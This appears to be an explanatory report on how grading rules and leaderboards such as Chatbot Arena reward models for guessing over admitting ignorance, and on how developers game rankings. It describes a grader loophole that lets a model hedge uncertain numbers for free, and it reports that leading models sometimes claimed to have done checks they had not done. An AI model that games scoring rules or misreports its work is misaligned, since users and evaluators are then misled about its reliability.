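Language models do much of this grading, and they have trouble with replies that fall between an answer and an admission of ignorance. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade the same replies ten times and examined the replies whose grades varied most. These included soft refusals and claims that the information doesn't exist. Haas and colleagues then rewrote the grading instructions so that a reply listing several candidate answers counts as an abstention unless it settles on one.

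Their treatment of numbers shows how a developer could exploit such rules. If the recorded answer is 120,000, "100k" counts as an error but "around 100k" counts as an abstention. If the grader also accepted "around 120k" as correct, a model could put "around" before every uncertain number. It would earn a point when right and lose nothing when wrong, so a penalty for errors would no longer discourage guessing. Users would see confident-looking numbers where the leaderboard recorded abstentions.

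Benchmarks also score vague answers differently. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) treat a reply that is too vague to make a factual claim as an abstention. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) counts vague replies as errors, along with false claims that no record exists. The same vague reply could therefore score 0 on one leaderboard and −3 on another, even if both use the same penalty for errors.

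Better instructions can help a grader tell abstentions from errors. When Ko and colleagues added examples of false refusals, irrelevant answers and garbled text to the grader's instructions, its agreement with human experts on this distinction rose from 75% to 98%, though they checked only one model's replies. Wei and colleagues had earlier read 300 replies to the original SimpleQA and disagreed with the grader on only two.

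In a less encouraging test, the three graders in *AbstentionBench* (2025) recognized only 75% to 83% of the abstentions that people had identified. If a grader marked a fifth of C's 50 abstentions as errors, C's score at a penalty of 3 would fall from 30 to 0. Such mistakes hurt cautious models most because they abstain most often.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes two safeguards against grading errors. The grader can answer "unknown" when it is unclear whether a reply matches the recorded answer, and the final score averages three separate grades. Averaging reduces random errors but not mistakes the grader makes every time. People can find such mistakes by checking borderline replies.

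An organiser could avoid the problem by counting only a fixed phrase, such as "I abstain", but Moon shows why models need to know about such a rule. When one model had not been told to use a particular phrase, a language model counted 20% of its replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. But the line that told models to use "I abstain" also raised their abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Because the line changes how models behave, an organiser who adds it has to run every model again. Changing only the grader avoids this, because the new grader can mark the old replies if the organiser has kept them.

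## Chatbot Arena and the competitive pressures on AI companies

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. A visitor asks a question, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The company that grew out of it, LMArena, shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

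Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. If one model's rating is *D* points above another's, and ties are ignored, its chance of winning a vote between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. The method accounts for each opponent's strength, so two models can be compared even if they have never been matched against each other. But the votes reward truth and justified confidence only when voters notice them.

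### Private tests before a public score

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies had tested many unnamed versions of a model and published a score only for the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for images. They found none from academic labs.

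Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names to see what a company could gain. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. A company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that luck. With the same margin of error, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

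Companies usually test versions that differ from one another. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, although another passage of their paper gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. It also said any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's system had room for, under a policy published in March 2024.

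Some other disagreements were about definitions. LMArena said that open models took part in 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Singh and colleagues had counted "fully open-source" models (8.9%) separately from models that only have downloadable weights (29.7%), which total 38.6%. Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

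Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 2026, includes neither rule. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is finished. But a model tested before release now has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes. If a developer lists a model shortly before its public release, it must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. They made the request after finding that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while only 47 were officially retired.

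New votes will correct a score that was inflated by luck, but they don't change which version the company chose. If voters like one version better because it is friendlier or sounds more certain, it will keep its lead. LMArena considers it good when testing helps companies fit their models to the preferences of millions of people, but the effect on honesty depends on what those people prefer.

### Do people prefer confident answers?

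People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may not notice a confident mistake, whereas people who watched a weather forecast on television found out the next day whether it had rained.

Several experiments suggest that people reward confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied human ratings that developers use to train models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that the problem also occurs in languages other than English.

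Other results are more favorable to caution. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but their answers were more accurate. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, found that people trusted a model more and were more satisfied with it when it expressed a medium amount of uncertainty than when it expressed a lot or very little.

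These experiments tested different things. People may accept an answer that comes with a caution, because it is still useful, but vote against "I don't know", which gives them no answer.

In July 2026, Arena checked more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles. It found only a weak positive relationship between how often people preferred a model and how accurate its claims were. Replies that avoided errors by giving no information did poorly in the votes, and Arena noted that a long reply full of facts could win despite containing mistakes. Because models differ in many other ways, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

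Presentation affects votes. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the leaderboard, adjusted the ratings for reply length and the use of headings, bold text and lists. On difficult prompts, this put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a tie for first place and moved Llama 3.1 405B up to third. An organiser could adjust for confident wording in the same way, but that would treat justified and unjustified confidence alike.

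### Why a company can lose by being honest alone

Accuracy rankings put similar pressure on companies, even though no one votes. Suppose two companies' models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions and have a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that guesses beats one that abstains 55 to 50 on accuracy, but loses 10 to 50 if each wrong answer subtracts a point.

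Now suppose first place is worth 4 units of profit, which the companies split if they tie, and a company earns 1 more unit if its model abstains, because customers suffer fewer errors. The table shows each company's profit.

| Company A's model | Company B's model | Ranked by accuracy: A, B | Ranked with an error penalty: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Guesses | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Abstains | Guesses | 1, 4 | 5, 0 |
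| Guesses | Abstains | 4, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Abstains | Abstains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Under accuracy scoring, each company earns more by guessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore guess and earn 2, although they would earn 3 if both abstained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With an error penalty, each company earns more by abstaining, so neither has to trust the other to abstain.

Both companies would abstain even under accuracy scoring if customers valued honesty at more than 2 units, half the value of first place. A company can also avoid the dilemma by training a model to abstain in ordinary use but guess when a test's instructions call for it, as the newer OpenAI model did in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. This works only if the test states its rules or the company submits a special version of the model.

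### What companies do with rankings

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case of a company entering a special version of its model in Chatbot Arena. In April 2025, Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the publicly available version, published more than 2,000 of the battles, and changed its policies.

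Companies also use the rankings while developing models. LMArena said in a January 2026 press release that OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models for practical uses and user preferences. Singh and colleagues write that a developer often has several candidate models that are good at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can settle the choice between them.

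Training on data from the votes may help too. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions graded by a language model. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the gain may not carry over to its leaderboard.

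First place can be valuable even in a minor category. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that a developer might submit a model with no chance of winning overall because it could lead a category such as open or inexpensive models. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that high positions are worth real money, especially from investors, but he doesn't estimate how much.

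This evidence shows that companies tailor models to rankings and select the results they publish. It is weaker evidence that they penalize honesty when choosing models. Google announced Gemini 3's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam without its calibration error, but that doesn't show how Google chose the model. None of these cases documents a company rejecting a version because it said "I don't know" too often. To establish that, researchers would need to see the versions a company rejected and the scores it used to compare them.

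### A game between developers

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, analyse this competition mathematically. Each developer has a model of a certain quality and can raise its score by training it specifically for the benchmark. If *R* is the reward for the model's rank and *c*(*e*) is the cost of an amount *e* of extra training, the developer's profit is

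*R* − *c*(*e*).

Developers know the quality of one another's models, but the organiser sees only the scores. The question is whether the game has an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two developers have models that would score 71 and 70 without extra training. First place is worth 10 units more than second, and each additional point costs 1 unit. If neither does extra training, the second developer can overtake the first for slightly more than 1 unit. The first responds, and they keep outspending each other until the second would have to pay more than 10 units to lead. The second then stops spending. The first no longer has a reason to spend either, but once it stops, the second can overtake it cheaply again.

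The general proof follows the same logic. Chen and colleagues first show that in any equilibrium the models must be ranked by quality, because a better model needs less extra training to reach a high score. The developer of the weakest model would then be spending money on extra training and still finishing last, so it would do better to spend nothing. The next developer up could then also stop without losing its place, and so could each developer above it. An equilibrium is therefore possible only if nobody does any extra training. But if any developer can overtake the model directly above it for less than the higher place is worth, it will do so, and no equilibrium exists.

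According to the paper's abstract, current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem applies only when overtaking a competitor takes few enough resources and developers don't choose their training at random. Chen and colleagues acknowledge leaving out noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors, both of which occur on real leaderboards.

#### Giving every model the same tuning

Their remedy is "tune-before-test", which Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2025. Before scoring the models, the organiser trains them all for the benchmark on the same data. Extra training helps less and less as a model approaches its limit, so a developer has to spend much more to overtake a rival. With enough shared tuning, overtaking costs more than it is worth. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which no developer does further training for the benchmark and the ranking follows quality.

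Chen and colleagues illustrated this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for quality. Without shared tuning, 18 additional training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing it would have taken at least 384,668 more. They estimated that number by extending curves fitted to about 3,000 steps of training far beyond the range they observed. This extrapolation supports the claim that overtaking becomes much harder, but not the exact figure.

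The remedy has practical drawbacks. The organiser must be able to train every model, so companies that keep their models private would have to allow this. The tested versions are also no longer the ones customers use.

It also leaves out honesty, because each model in the game has one quality and one score, and Chen and colleagues don't consider whether a model abstains or states its confidence accurately. If the benchmark uses accuracy, tuning every model for it could teach them all to guess. This would make the comparison of their knowledge fairer, as it did when Kalai and colleagues told every model to guess, but the ranking would still give no credit for admitting ignorance. An organiser could instead tune all the models using a score that penalises errors.

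How a leaderboard combines results can also affect what companies build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites theoretical work by Donahue and Raghavan, who found that ranking by ordinary win rate can push developers toward similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise. A weighted ranking could in principle give a company a reason to specialise in reliability.

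### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

Competition can also affect the organisations that set tests. Until early 2016, the SAT, a US college admission test, gave one point for a correct multiple-choice answer, deducted a quarter point for a wrong one, and gave zero for a blank. The College Board dropped the deduction when it introduced a redesigned test that March.

With five options, the old penalty only cancelled the average gain from a random guess, so a student who could rule out even one option still did better by guessing among the rest.

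The College Board announced the change in 2014 and said that simpler scoring would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. The SAT's main competitor, the ACT, already had no penalty and had overtaken the SAT in number of test takers in 2012. Competition was therefore a plausible motive for making the SAT more attractive, but the timing doesn't prove that it caused this change. The official reason is also believable by itself, because a penalty can lower the scores of students who are merely timid or misunderstand the rule.

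AI companies can choose which leaderboard to advertise, just as students could choose between the SAT and the ACT. If an organiser adopts an error penalty, companies may prefer to quote a ranking without one. But the organiser can still test any publicly available model, whereas the College Board couldn't test students who had signed up for the ACT instead.

Arena also relies on income from the companies it ranks. The Next Web (2026) reports that Arena's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, comes from selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. This gives Arena a reason to avoid changes that many of its customers would dislike, though it doesn't show that they influence the rankings.

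### Who could move first

Leaderboard operators are best placed to start, because they can change the incentives for every company at once. Artificial Analysis's Omniscience Index already deducts points for errors. Arena took a smaller step on 14 July 2026, when it added an optional ranking that weights votes at 75% and factual accuracy at 25%.

To judge accuracy, Arena extracts the claims in each reply that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The reply with the higher average probability wins. If only one reply makes such claims, it ties if they are true overall and loses if they are false. A model therefore never loses on factual accuracy by abstaining.

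A model that admits it doesn't know an answer can still lose the vote. Suppose its rival answers correctly and it has a 10% chance of guessing right. On factual accuracy, abstaining earns a tie, worth half a point, while guessing earns a tie 10% of the time and otherwise loses. Guessing therefore lowers the model's expected accuracy score by up to 0.45 points, or about 0.11 after the 25% weighting. Since votes carry three times the weight, guessing improves the model's overall result if it raises the chance of winning the vote by more than about 15 percentage points. This is a rough guide, because Arena fits votes and accuracy together instead of adding up points. The penalty is smaller if the false claim is one of several in a reply, because Arena averages them.

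Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the 25% weight by arguing that a useless model could get a perfect score for factual accuracy by making no claims. That is a good reason not to rank by factual accuracy alone, but it doesn't explain why readers have to turn the new ranking on. The default matters because most of the leading models lose points when factual accuracy counts. Scores for OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or stayed level as Arena increased the weight, while those for Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Companies whose models lose points have little reason to quote the optional ranking.

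Arena has changed other scores for all models. Its "steerability" score for AI agents used to count only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the score has since September 2026 covered every turn that can be judged, and Arena promised to publish earlier results recalculated under the new rule. It could also recalculate earlier results if it made factual accuracy part of the main ranking.

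In October it also introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models on 90,000 sessions in which they carried out tasks for users. The index measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena (2026) found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have done checks they hadn't done. The index gives companies a reason to reduce this kind of dishonesty, but it is separate from the main ranking.

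Some companies also want the scoring rules to change. OpenAI promoted the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, and its published rules for its models say that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI can act on this without waiting for its rivals, but the payoff table shows why it would prefer them to face the same scoring.

Buyers can penalize errors without any leaderboard's agreement. A law firm that has to find and correct invented court cases bears the cost, so it could test models on its own questions, state a penalty that reflects that cost, and choose the model with the best score. Choosing models this way increases the value of abstaining in the payoff table. But a small buyer has little influence on how a company trains its models, and a private test doesn't affect the public ranking. Large buyers, such as governments and hospital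 groups, could have more influence by publishing the penalties they use and asking every bidder for results under them.

Standards bodies could define abstention and provide common wording for penalties, so that buyers and leaderboard operators don't each have to invent their own. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary guidance that lists confidently stated falsehoods, which it calls "confabulation", among the risks of generative AI. The guidance doesn't set an error penalty for benchmarks.
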